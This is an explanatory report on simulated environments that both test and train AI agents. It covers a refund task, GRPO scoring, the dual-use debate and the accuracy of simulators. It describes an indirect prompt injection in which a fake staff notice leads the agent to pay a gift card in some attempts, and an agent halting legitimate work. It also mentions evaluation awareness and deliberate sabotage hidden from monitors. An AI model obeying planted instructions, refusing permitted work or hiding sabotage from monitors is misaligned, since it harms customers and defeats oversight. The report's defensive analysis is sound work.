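# Simulated environments for testing AI agents that also serve to train them

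## How one simulated environment can both test and train an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as calling software tools, clicking through web pages, typing commands or moving a robot's arm. An agent that makes a mistake can send money to a stranger or delete a company's files, so developers first run it in a simulated environment. This is software that stands in for a real website, computer, workplace or physical scene, receiving the agent's actions and returning the results.

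The software that tests an agent can also train it, because testing and training both need a place for the agent to act and a way to score the results. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks repeatedly while a training program adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company that builds a realistic simulated shop to catch its agent's mistakes therefore also has much of what it needs to make the agent more capable, and people disagree about how worrying this is.

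*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, defines most of the terms used here. A task is one problem with fixed inputs and criteria for success. An episode (Anthropic's word is "trial") is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to the end. A trajectory is the record of that attempt, including the agent's actions and the environment's responses. A grader is the program, model or person that scores the episode. When a training program uses the score to change the agent, the score is called a reward.

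Researchers have used environments for both training and testing agents for as long as they have shared them with each other. The Arcade Learning Environment (2012) turned Atari video games into tasks with rewards based on the game score, and OpenAI Gym (2016) put a common interface on those games and on many simulated control problems. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, lists both among the benchmarks the field used to measure its progress. Agents also learned in these environments, and the benchmark results measured how well they had learned.

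### One step in a simulated shop

At each step of an episode the environment carries out one computation:

(next state, observation) = f(state, action; configuration)

The formula follows the one *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses for its simulator of professional jobs. It fits an ordinary web shop equally well, such as one where the agent works at the customer-service desk.

- The state is everything true in the shop at that moment. Order 4417 is a pair of headphones; the customer paid $40 by card and received them nine days ago; no refund exists.
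- The action is whatever the agent does next, such as a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount.
- The function f is the shop's machinery. It checks the request against the rules, writes a refund record and prepares a reply.
- The next state contains the refund record, and the shop's balance is $40 lower.
- The observation is the part that comes back to the agent, here a confirmation page. It is much narrower than the state, since the agent sees one page while the database holds every order.
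- The configuration is what the tester fixes before the episode: the catalogue, the available tools, the opening records, a 30-day limit on refunds. With a seven-day limit, the same action in the same state would bring back a refusal.

The difference between state and observation matters for grading. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends its episode by saying it has booked a flight. That message is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database. A grader that reads only the closing message can pass an agent that booked nothing.

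The function f contains no goal, so tasks and scores have to come from somewhere else. In TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, for example, Google gave its SIMA agent goals to reach inside worlds generated by its Genie 3 model, and Genie 3 received the agent's actions but not the goals. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) lists three components of a full learned simulator: the dynamics (the role of f here), a model of rewards and a distribution of realistic tasks. It proposes using them together for both training and evaluation. Whether an episode tests or trains the agent depends on how the developer uses the score.

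### Three ways to build the shop

Engineers can build the environment by hand. They install or write real software, seal it off from the internet and fill it with invented records. Standard examples are WebArena, a set of browser tasks, and OSWorld, which gives the agent a whole desktop computer. The main advantage is that a grader can inspect the environment's exact state. According to Anthropic, WebArena's checks include whether an order went through in the backend as well as whether the confirmation page appeared. OSWorld's scripts check files, application settings and databases after the agent has finished. The drawback is the labour of building software, data and checks for every new line of business.

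AI systems can do much of that work. In November 2026, Google's Chrome security team described an isolated imitation of the web, with thousands of simulated sites, for testing the agent that browses on a user's behalf. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, a person specifies only the user journeys to test. A research agent then drafts the requirements, which for a shop include filters, a cart that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code, and critic agents click through the result, report faults and check the repairs. The agent under test visits a real address such as youtube.com, but a local proxy intercepts the request and returns the generated site. The team uses real addresses because an obviously fake one can produce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which can change how it behaves.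 Once built, a replica is ordinary code that keeps a state, and engineers can restore the same clean starting point before every run.

A world model replaces the shop's code with a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. The agent submits a refund request, and the model generates the reply that a shop would probably have sent. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, reports that vision researchers often use the term "world model" for a generator of video or 3D scenes, while people who work on language agents can mean a simulation in text. The survey's core definition covers both uses. A world model predicts the next state from a state and an action, and an agent chooses the actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts the text that a terminal, phone or website would return. For robots, Yang describes video models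 that predict what the camera would show after each movement, with a second model that watches the predicted video and rates the attempt.

A text world model can simulate a workplace for which no public software exists, as long as the model has learned how such a workplace operates. But it has no database. In a simulator like that of Hu and colleagues, the state exists only implicitly in the conversation so far, so a grader has to judge the trajectory against a written list of criteria. If the model loses track of a $40 refund ten steps later, there is no underlying record to correct it.

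### A refund task as a test

Suppose the customer with the headphones asks for her money back. The agent must check the order and refund $40 to the original card. The tester has also changed one item in the configuration so that the page with the customer's message contains a line, made to look like a staff notice, with instructions to send refunds to a gift card. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that the agent reads while working. Google plants such instructions in text, images and the accessibility labels that screen readers use.

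The grader in this example is a short program that gives a score of 1 if the database shows $40 refunded to the original card and no other payment, and 0 otherwise. Real graders often check more. In a refund test that Anthropic sketches, code checks that the agent confirmed the customer's identity, kept the refund within $100 and closed the ticket. A language model then judges from the transcript whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly.

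An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so the tester resets the shop and runs the task eight times. Five attempts pass. In attempts 3 and 6 the agent obeys the planted line and pays the gift card. In attempt 8 it stops at the suspicious text and never issues the refund.

The agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, or 62.5%. Eight attempts give only an imprecise estimate, with a standard 95% interval of about 31% to 86%. The rate also makes the agent look more reliable than it would be at a refund desk, where customers need it to work every time. If the true rate is 62.5%, the chance of three correct refunds in a row is 0.625³, or about 24%. The list of failures is at least as useful as the success rate because it shows two faults that need different fixes. In some attempts the agent obeyed text written by a stranger, and in others it refused to finish legitimate work. An engineer might respond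 to attempts 3 and 6 by restricting the refund tool to the original payment method. Nothing in this procedure has changed the model inside the agent.

### The same eight attempts as training

A training program can start from the same trajectories and scores. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. It compares each attempt with the others on the same task. The average score here is 0.625, and subtracting it gives each attempt's advantage:

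| Attempts | Result | Score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | Correct refund | 1 | +0.375 | +0.77 |
| 3, 6 | Money to the gift card | 0 | −0.625 | −1.29 |
| 8 | No refund | 0 | −0.625 | −1.29 |

The last column appears because the standard method also divides by the spread of scores within the group, here 0.484. The update then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, as *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, explains. It does so by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each change is deliberately small. Let r be the probability of an action under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that produced the attempt, and let A be the advantage. For each action the program tries to increase

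min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, an action from a successful attempt earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely, and the push against an action from a failed attempt stops once it has become 20% less likely. A separate penalty can keep the model close to a fixed reference version.

The method gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage, so it does not identify which step caused a failure. *ReMaRL* (2026) keeps this feature in a recent application, while *FIPO* (2026) describes it as a weakness. In attempt 3, the harmless lookup of order 4417 receives the same negative push as the payment to the gift card. Comparison within the group corrects much of this. If all eight attempts begin with that lookup, it receives five pushes of +0.375 and three of −0.625, which sum to zero. The net effect is mainly on the steps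 where good and bad attempts differ, such as what the agent did after reading the planted line.

What the agent learns therefore depends on the grader. The cautious halt in attempt 8 gets the same score of 0 as the theft in attempt 3. If the developer gave the halt half a point, the average would rise to 0.6875, and attempt 8 would have an advantage of about −0.19, compared with about −0.69 for each of the two thefts. The score also rewards both resistance to the planted instruction and skill at refunds. If the developer removed the planted line from the configuration and changed nothing else, the same procedure would simply make the agent better at customer service.

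Errors in the grader do more damage in training than in a test. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Someone who reads the transcript of a test can overrule the grader, but a training program would have penalized the better solution, possibly thousands of times, before anyone noticed the error.

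### What training needs beyond a test

Eight episodes can reveal a serious flaw in an agent, but training on so few would barely change the model. A modest training run of 1,000 updates, each using 64 tasks with eight attempts per task, would take 512,000 episodes. Live websites are unsuitable for training at this scale. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025) reports that developers want to run thousands of agents at once, and that sites such as Amazon and Airbnb often bar bots, particularly those that repeat one task. A training simulator must therefore run in many parallel copies and reset with little compute. Careful testing also requires resets, but fewer of them.

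The tasks must vary too. An agent that saw order 4417 half a million times could memorise the order number and the button's position. Ray and colleagues guarded against this in their simulated scenes by randomising the layout at the start of each episode. Attacks need the same variety, and a good testing system already supplies much of it. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) reports that Google's pipeline produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day per engineer, compared with a few dozen for an engineer working by hand.

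Task difficulty matters in training because if all eight attempts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) connects this problem with tasks that are too easy or too hard. A tester would welcome eight passes, but they contribute nothing to this training update. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will pass all eight attempts about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), so the developer has to keep finding tasks that the agent sometimes fails. Designers of capability tests look for similar tasks, and Anthropic advises them to begin with a low pass rate.

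Scoring has to be automatic because nobody can read 512,000 transcripts. A specialist can read eight in an afternoon and will probably notice things that no program would detect. Code that queries a database is fast and cheap to run. A model grading against written criteria costs more and can be inconsistent, but it can still grade far more transcripts than people can.

Finally, the developer needs a way to turn trajectories into changes in the agent. The update above requires access to the model's parameters, the recorded actions with their probabilities, and the scores, which is why an environment's operator may withhold the scores. A simpler method is to train the model to imitate the successful trajectories. An outside tester who can only send requests to someone else's model usually can't do either. The company that owns the model can, and if its test suite already has resets, varied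 tasks and automatic graders, it mostly needs to add computing power and a training program.

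## The arguments over whether the defensive use outweighs the training use

A good test suite is also most of a training system, so anyone who builds one, and especially anyone who sells it or gives it away, has to judge whether the benefit of catching failures outweighs the risk of the capability it may add. People who agree on how the software works still disagree about this, mostly because they disagree about what would have happened without the suite.

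### Failures too costly to discover in reality

The basic argument for building simulators is that some failures do permanent damage, and a simulator can reveal many of them beforehand. The refund agent sent money to a thief in two of eight attempts, but the shop was simulated, so no customer lost anything. Yang gives more serious examples, in which an agent learning on a live user account moves the owner's money or does something malicious and irreversible on the internet. Yang therefore wants agents to do most of their training and evaluation inside a world model, and to act in the real world only occasionally, to collect data and confirm results.

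Opponents can accept all of this and still argue that it justifies only testing. Testing needs far fewer episodes than training, and a developer could keep the environment out of its training program. Yang wants both uses because the goal is greater capability, and the paper presents world models as the way to build superhuman agents in robotics, machine-learning engineering and science. Its discussion of alternative views covers two rival technical approaches but not the harm that success could cause. Readers who share Yang's goal have no dilemma to resolve, but the paper offers little to persuade those who fear more capable agents.

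Training an agent in a simulated environment also makes the environment less useful as a test. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulated evaluation is good evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system being evaluated. An agent that has trained in a simulator for weeks has had time to learn the simulator's mistakes, and Yang also lists the exploitation of such mistakes as a risk.

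### "Developers will build them anyway"

The counterfactual argument is that AI companies want training environments badly enough to get them from someone, so building one more for safety adds little to the capabilities they would have developed anyway.

There is decent evidence of strong demand for training environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI developers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. An employee of one vendor guessed that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 to 20 times. A replica of an ordinary website costs around $20,000, which a large AI company can easily afford, so if one simulated shop were withheld, the company could buy another.

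The claim that nobody can stop this demand draws on an older argument. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* argued in 2002 that the world probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews historical bans and finds that they tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong and when many parties are involved. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, and failed largely because code is easy to move. Simulated environments are also code, but the computing power for a large training run is much harder to hide, so a government that wanted to limit training would probably do better to start with computing power.

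The best reply to the claim that somebody will build environments is that they may not build an equally good one as soon. Barber and Denain describe the supply of high-quality environments and tasks as a key bottleneck for AI capabilities. A researcher at one AI lab told them that many website clones are buggy and useless. If good environments are scarce, one more could matter quite a lot.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* (2025) argues that better environments probably drove a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. It concludes that further improvements to them are already part of the existing trend, so forecasters should not expect a sudden jump when environments get better. But the trend consists of individual contributions and would not continue if every supplier stopped. The argument is therefore a reason to expect steady progress, but only weak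 evidence for the other side's view that any particular environment makes no difference.

### Good tests as good lessons

The main argument against building these environments is that improving a test of a dangerous skill also tends to make it more useful for training that skill. Difficulty is one example. If every agent scores zero, the tester can't tell whether one of them is getting close, so the tester includes easier tasks, which also help training. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that an agent solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, with harder ones in reserve, and one said that developers might drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

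How much this matters depends on what earns a high score. Training on the refund test mostly teaches the agent to ignore planted instructions, which is what the tester wants. In a test of whether an agent can break into a company's network, the agent scores well by breaking in. The tester could reward the agent for refusing instead, but this is poor protection once other people have the environment, since they can write a grader that rewards the break-in again.

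Free environments raise a separate worry, that they may help criminals who could not have built their own. A large AI company can pay for its own replica of a corporate network, but a small criminal group perhaps cannot. Prime Intellect already runs an open hub for sharing environments and, as Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes, helps customers train their own agents. The reply is that small teams also lack good tests, and a free environment lets them find failures they would otherwise have shipped. That seems convincing for a simulated shop, but for a simulated break-in, the benefit to honest small teams has to be weighed against the help to a few dishonest ones, because publishing the environment makes it available to both.

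### Differential technological development

Because bans cannot fully stop a dangerous technology, Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive. This approach, called differential technological development, means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, for example, he would promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors and delay biological weapons for as long as possible, because the world is safer if the defences come first, even if both eventually exist.

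Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed this into an approach for governments, funders and companies. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing, which Sandberg, a co-author, illustrates in his own chapter:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. A developer who finds a fault in a simulator and repairs the agent is doing something similar.
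- Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing the risky technology. Attacks collected in a simulator could serve this purpose if an engineer used them to improve a separate program that blocks suspicious payments.
- Substitutes deliver the same benefit at less risk, as clean energy does. A simulated bank is a substitute for letting an agent learn on real accounts.

An environment can fit the approach in several ways, but it can also speed up the technology that creates the risk. Bostrom regarded advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except that when a responsible country makes them, they can strengthen it against potential enemies. By analogy, an environment that teaches attack and defence equally well is neutral at best if it is published openly, but could clearly improve security if careful developers keep it to themselves. The analogy is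 imperfect because someone has to decide which developers are careful, and a company under commercial pressure to release its next agent may not judge itself impartially.

Sandbrink and colleagues require that people be able to anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing. The effects of a narrow environment are fairly easy to anticipate. For example, a collection of planted instructions will predictably be useful for work on prompt injection. The effects of a complete simulated desktop are harder to anticipate because an agent could learn almost any office skill on it, and Sandberg warns that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies. A single builder has little influence over the timing of the whole field, but a funder can pay for attacks and safety graders before paying for another thousand spreadsheet tasks. Training environments are widely available,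 but the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) argues that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

Researchers also disagree about whether making AI systems more capable helps or harms safety. Some argue that it helps, because the safety of a system is hard to study before the system exists. *A note about differential technological development* rejects this. It distinguishes work that many people can do at once from work that has to happen in sequence, such as finding a new conceptual framework, which in the worst case might take a new generation of researchers. On this view, an environment that brings dangerous systems forward by a few months takes time away from sequential work, and extra staff cannot make up for the loss. The strength of this argument depends on whether the remaining safety problems need new concepts or mostly more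 engineering, which no single environment can settle.

### Should safety researchers supply training environments?

Users of an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss strategy have debated this question as it applies to startups. One commenter warned that encouraging young people to found safety organisations would mostly produce companies that sell environments to large AI developers and are only loosely connected to safety. He gave the example of an environment for navigating Wikipedia. Its makers could say that it improves safety by reducing false statements by AI systems, but he would regard it as plain capabilities work. He guessed, without confidence, that such companies make things worse overall, though he was more open to environments that train AI systems to monitor other systems.

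Another commenter thought that environments more closely related to safety are net positive, although he would prefer the most experienced safety researchers to do other things. He argued that current AI systems often write insecure code or claim success at tasks they have failed, so catching a system writing insecure code reveals little about whether it did so deliberately. Training away the ordinary errors would make a deliberate one easier to notice and let developers set their monitors to raise an alarm more readily.

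A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an honest system writes insecure code by accident in 5% of tasks, and a system that is secretly sabotaging its users writes it in 6%, counting both accidental and deliberate cases. An observer who starts with a 1% suspicion of sabotage and sees one insecure program should raise that suspicion only to about 1.2%. If training reduces accidents to 0.1% and doesn't change the deliberate cases, the rates become 0.1% and 1.1%, and the same observation should raise the suspicion to about 10%. But if the training also teaches a saboteur to hide its work better, there will be fewer warnings, and each may be no more informative than before.

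The second commenter thought the main drawback was the loss of warning signs. Better training could make AI companies look more competent than they are and prevent some of the small, public failures that might persuade people to slow down. But he expected the remaining failures to be more informative, because a company that had already done the obvious training could not dismiss an incident by promising to do it next time. Researchers could also train a version of the system without the safety environments to see what problems those environments were hiding. He tied his position to a belief that ordinary methods, executed well, have a better than even chance of producing AI systems competent and trustworthy enough to take over safety research. Someone who puts that chance at 5% has much less reason to supply the environments and more reason to want early failures to happen publicly.

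An earlier discussion, *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, asked whether some products are harmful no matter who makes them, with training environments as a possible example. It also relayed the complaint that people who build evaluations are doing AI companies' work for them. One participant listed evaluation and security companies as good for safety, and companies that speed up AI without any compensating benefit as bad. This sorting is reasonable for most businesses, but a simulated network can belong on both lists, depending on the customer. *The case for AGI safety products* offers a more useful test of whether a product speeds up safety "directly and differentially". The Wikipedia environment would probably fail this test because any safety benefit would come from making the agent better in general, while a set of prompt injections with a good grader would probably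 pass.

### Adding up benefits and harms

These arguments concern different quantities, and it helps to write them down. Let D be the harm that testing in the environment averts, and S the safety that developers gain by training in it. Let C be the harm from the capability that the environment can add. Only part of that harm depends on the decision to build, so let q be the share of C that would not have happened anyway. Finally, let r be the share of this training use that access limits prevent. Building is net positive when

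D + S > q(1 − r)C

The counterfactual argument is that q is small. The argument about good lessons is that C is large for dangerous skills, and the worry about free environments is that publishing them sets r to zero in the cases where q is high. Someone who expects more capable agents to do more good than harm, as Yang appears to, will treat C as negative, and the inequality then holds whenever the environment has any safety value.

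Access limits also affect the left side. Under evaluation-only access, a developer may have an agent tested in the environment but may not train on it. Fewer teams will find failures, and those that do may not be able to replay them, so D falls. S falls to zero if everyone follows the rule. Compared with open release, a limit that prevents a share r of the harmful training is worthwhile only when

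qrC > loss of D + loss of S

People who make such tools take this loss seriously. In another discussion on the same forum, someone developing alignment techniques explained why he had not promised to refuse leading AI companies as customers. He argued that a technique has no value unless someone uses it when it matters.

### Two cases with invented numbers

The first environment is a simulated shop with thousands of planted instructions. The second is a simulated company network that an agent tries to break into, so its developer can learn how dangerous the agent is before release. All the numbers in the table are invented and show expected harm in millions of dollars.

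| | Shop, open | Shop, evaluation-only | Network, open | Network, evaluation-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, harm averted by testing | 40 | 28 | 50 | 35 |
| S, safety gained by training | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C, harm from added capability | 30 | 30 | 400 | 400 |
| q, share that would not have happened anyway | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| r, share prevented by limits | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Remaining harm, q(1 − r)C | 6 | 0.6 | 120 | 12 |
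| Net benefit | +59 | +27.4 | −65 | +23 |

With these numbers, open release is the right choice for the shop. Limits would prevent $5.4 million of harm but give up $37 million of safety, mostly because developers could no longer train their agents to resist the attacks. Even without the counterfactual argument (q = 1, meaning that none of the added capability would have arrived otherwise), open release would still be better by 65 − 30 = $35 million.

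For the network, by contrast, S is small because the environment mainly teaches attack, and C is large because an agent that can break into a simulated company may be able to break into a real one. Limits on training prevent $108 million of harm but give up $20 million in safety benefits. They can make the project beneficial rather than harmful, but with D at $35 million and S at zero, they have to prevent at least 71% of the harmful training for the project to break even.

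A single percentage also makes limits on software look too reliable, because one stolen copy can reach everyone. Suppose the limits have a 70% chance of holding perfectly and otherwise fail completely. The expected remaining harm is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 400 = $36 million, and the project makes a small expected loss. Bostrom similarly argues that imperfect enforcement of a ban is good enough for some technologies, but that with others a single breach could be fatal.

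### Where the account is weakest

The share q is the hardest quantity to observe because it depends on what would have happened if nobody had built the environment. Vendors often don't even know how customers use the environments they have built. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the company's environments to produce example trajectories or for reinforcement learning, the founder thought that would be hard to answer.

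A rough estimate of q is not good enough for deciding on open release of the network, because the project goes from a net gain to a net loss when q passes 55/400, or about 14%. It gains $15 million if q is 10% and loses $25 million if q is 20%. I doubt anyone can estimate q that finely. Under evaluation-only access with r at 0.9, the project stays positive until q reaches 87.5%. A builder who cannot estimate q may therefore do better to look for an arrangement under which q hardly matters, though the result then depends heavily on r.

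People also tend to apply the counterfactual to only one side. If a rival would have released a similar network next year, much of the harm would have happened anyway, but so might much of the testing. Suppose the rival's version brings q down to 0.1 and would also have provided 80% of the safety benefit. Open release then adds $11 million in safety benefit and $40 million in harm. The counterfactual argument is strongest when other developers are building private training environments with no attacks or safety graders, since these would supply the capability without the tests. It is much weaker when the rival is another safety group with the same plan.

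The argument that others will build an environment anyway can justify almost anything if nobody has to say who would build it, when, and how well. Suppose eleven suppliers offered equally good environments and any ten of them could meet all the demand. Each could truthfully say that withdrawing alone would change nothing, but if all eleven stayed for that reason, together they would produce all of the harm.

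Sandberg describes a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken actor is enough to impose a bad outcome on everyone. Suppose ten teams each consider publishing an environment that would do net harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with thirty teams it is about 96%. The prediction that somebody will publish may then be correct, but only because somebody will misjudge the environment, so it hardly justifies publishing first. Sandberg recommends better coordination and pooling of information. He also notes that if an environment is beneficial, a single funder who sees this is enough to get it built.

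Finally, the inequality adds up harms that fall on different people. The company that tests its agent avoids lawsuits and angry customers, and may earn money from a more capable product. The harm from a better attacking agent could fall on a hospital that never bought the product and had no say in the decision. A company that counts only its own gains would publish the simulated network, because it would bear almost none of the $120 million of harm. Even in the version with a net benefit of $23 million, outsiders bear $12 million of expected harm, and the positive total does not show that they would agree to bear it.

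## Do results in a simulator predict what agents do in reality?

In the invented example of the simulated company network, with access limited to evaluation, testing averted $35 million of harm, and training that happened despite the limits caused $12 million. The $35 million assumes that the failures developers see in the simulator would also have happened in reality. If only a third of them would have, testing would avert less than $12 million and the project would do net harm.

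Training can tolerate a much less accurate simulator than testing can. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained agents to search in entirely fictional worlds, and the agents became better at searching the real web. An inaccurate environment can therefore keep much of its training value and still be a poor test, so anyone who justifies building an environment on safety grounds needs evidence that it is accurate.

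### Ranking agents correctly while miscounting their failures

Suppose three agents each handle 1,000 real refunds and then 1,000 more in a simulator that reproduces only one in ten of the real failures.

| Agent | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 100 | 10 |
| B | 80% | 98% | 200 | 20 |
| C | 70% | 97% | 300 | 30 |

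Pairwise ranking agreement is the share of pairs of agents that the simulator puts in the same order as reality. All three pairs match here, so the agreement is 100%. A simulator that ordered agents at random would score about 50%.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, with 1 meaning a perfect upward line. In the table the simulated rate is always 90 plus a tenth of the real rate, so the correlation is exactly 1. But the absolute error, the gap between the simulated and real rates, is 9, 18 and 27 percentage points. A manager could use the simulated rates to choose the best of the three agents, but not to judge whether agent A is safe to release, because they would expect 10 bad refunds per thousand and get 100.

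Robotics papers often also use the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of rates, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). The MMRV weights ranking mistakes by the real differences in success rate. For each agent, the researcher finds the largest real difference between it and any agent the simulator misranks against it, then averages these values over all agents. If the simulator had swapped A and B, each would have a violation of 0.10 and C would have none, giving an MMRV of 0.067. In the actual table the MMRV is 0, a perfect score, even though the simulator misses 90% of the failures.

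### Simulated workplaces and the 85.7% figure

OccuBench, which Hu and colleagues published in April 2026, contains 382 tasks in 100 workplace scenarios, such as emergency triage and customs processing. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the workplace by writing the reply to each of the agent's tool calls. Of the 15 models tested as agents, GPT-5.2 completed the most tasks (79.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 the fewest (53.4%).

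Nine of the models also ran with the simulator instructed to inject faults. They completed an average of 67.5% of tasks in clean conditions and 62.6% with explicit faults, such as timeouts and server errors. With hidden faults, such as half a list or an out-of-date value returned without warning, the average fell to 53.4%. An agent can respond to an error message by trying again, but when it receives half a list, it first has to notice that something is missing. All nine models did worse with hidden faults than in clean conditions, and Kimi K2.5 fell furthest, from 64.1% to 40.6%.

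These percentages don't predict how often the agents would succeed at work. Hu and colleagues removed tasks that agents always or never solved, then kept the version of each remaining task with the lowest success rate, because hard tasks separate agents better. Faults also affected roughly a quarter of tool calls, since each episode had two faults by default, each affecting two consecutive calls, and a task took about 16 calls on average. The 14-point drop is good evidence that these agents often fail to notice missing data, but it doesn't measure how much damage this would do in an office where data rarely go missing.

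The researchers had no real triage desk for comparison, so they checked one simulator against another. They reran eight of the agents on the tasks with Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and the two simulators ranked 24 of them in the same order, which is the 85.7% agreement the paper reports. Hu and colleagues conclude that the rankings are reliable when the simulator is capable enough. The agreement is too weak to support that conclusion, because two language models trained on much of the same public text may get the same things wrong about how a customs office works.

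The paper also describes the four disagreements as small gaps between middle-ranked agents, but its table contains a larger gap. Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7, the lowest-ranked of the eight, by 10.2 points in Gemini's simulation and lost to it by 2.3 points in Qwen's. Kimi's completion rate was 64.1% in one and 52.4% in the other, so a developer who needed that rate could be wrong by about 12 points just from choosing the other simulator.

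GPT-5.2, the strongest agent in the study, was the worst simulator. When it played the workplace, the eight agents completed an average of only 29.3% of tasks, compared with 67.9% under Gemini and 63.4% under Qwen. Hu and colleagues traced three of the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.6:

- In an emergency department, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms that were not in the configuration. The agent used one of them, and the grader failed it for choosing the wrong room.
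- In a support centre, the agent had to hand an urgent ticket to a database specialist. GPT-5.2 left the only suitable person off the staff list, and the agent gave the ticket to a manager.
- In an online shop, the agent tried to authorise a return. GPT-5.2 rejected it because the return window had expired, a check that the task did not include.

The agent's plan was sound in all three cases, so a developer who saw only the scores would wrongly try to fix the agent. The average may be low partly because the researchers used only Gemini as the simulator when they checked that the benchmark's tasks were solvable.

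Yet GPT-5.2's simulation still ranked the agents fairly well. By a count from the published scores, it put 21 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order as Gemini's simulation did, with one tie. That is 75% agreement, even though the average completion rate fell by more than half in GPT-5.2's simulation. An agreement of 85.7% is better, but a simulator can clearly score quite well on this measure and still be unfit for estimating failure rates.

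### Scoring one reply at a time

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) includes AgentWorldBench, a test that compares simulated responses with real ones. The team recorded agents working in real terminals, websites, phones and other environments, then selected 2,170 moments. At each moment, a world model predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's next action. A language model compares the prediction with the real response and scores the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The test converts the average score to a scale from 0 to 100.

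The best overall score was 58.71, from the team's own larger model, followed by GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The best scores for tool calls and desktop computers were about 70, but the best for web search was 37.82. This makes sense because a model can learn what a terminal prints when a file is missing, but it can't infer from general knowledge what a changing website contains today.

A score of 58.71 is an average of marks for quality, not the percentage of replies that were correct. The marks also depend on the grader. The team tried three language models as graders, and they ranked the world models in largely the same order, with Spearman correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but some consistently gave lower marks than others. The published scores come from GPT-5.2, which gave the lowest marks of the three.

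The scores are harder to interpret for a whole episode, because every prediction in the benchmark starts from a real history. In a live simulation the history consists of the model's own earlier replies, so a mistake at step 3 becomes part of the history at step 4. If a world model makes an error that matters in 2% of its replies, independently each time, the chance of a 16-step episode without such an error is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. At 5% per reply, the chance is about 44%.

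Some simulator errors do no harm. If a simulated shop shows the wrong colour of headphones, the refund can still go to the right card. A simulator with mediocre accuracy scores could therefore produce the right outcome in most episodes, while one with high scores could ruin many of them by occasionally losing track of a payment. To learn whether simulator results predict real ones, researchers have to run the same agents through complete tasks in both settings.

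### Robots in simulators and on the table

Robotics researchers have made many comparisons between results in simulators and results on real robots, because tests on a real robot arm are slow and expensive but give a definite result. Their papers use the word "policy" for the trained controller, which this report calls the agent.

An early example is SIMPLER, a 2024 project by Li and colleagues, which introduced MMRV. They tested agents in hand-built physics simulations tuned to match the starting scenes of real trials. The agents had trained only on data from real robots. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, making such a simulation look enough like the real scene can take months of expert work, and soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate at all.

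The DeepMind team replaced the physics engine with Veo, a video model, which they trained further on robot recordings. Given the first images from the robot's four cameras and the movements the agent commands, Veo generates video of what should happen next. The team compared eight versions of an agent on five tasks with a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the agents achieved in reality.

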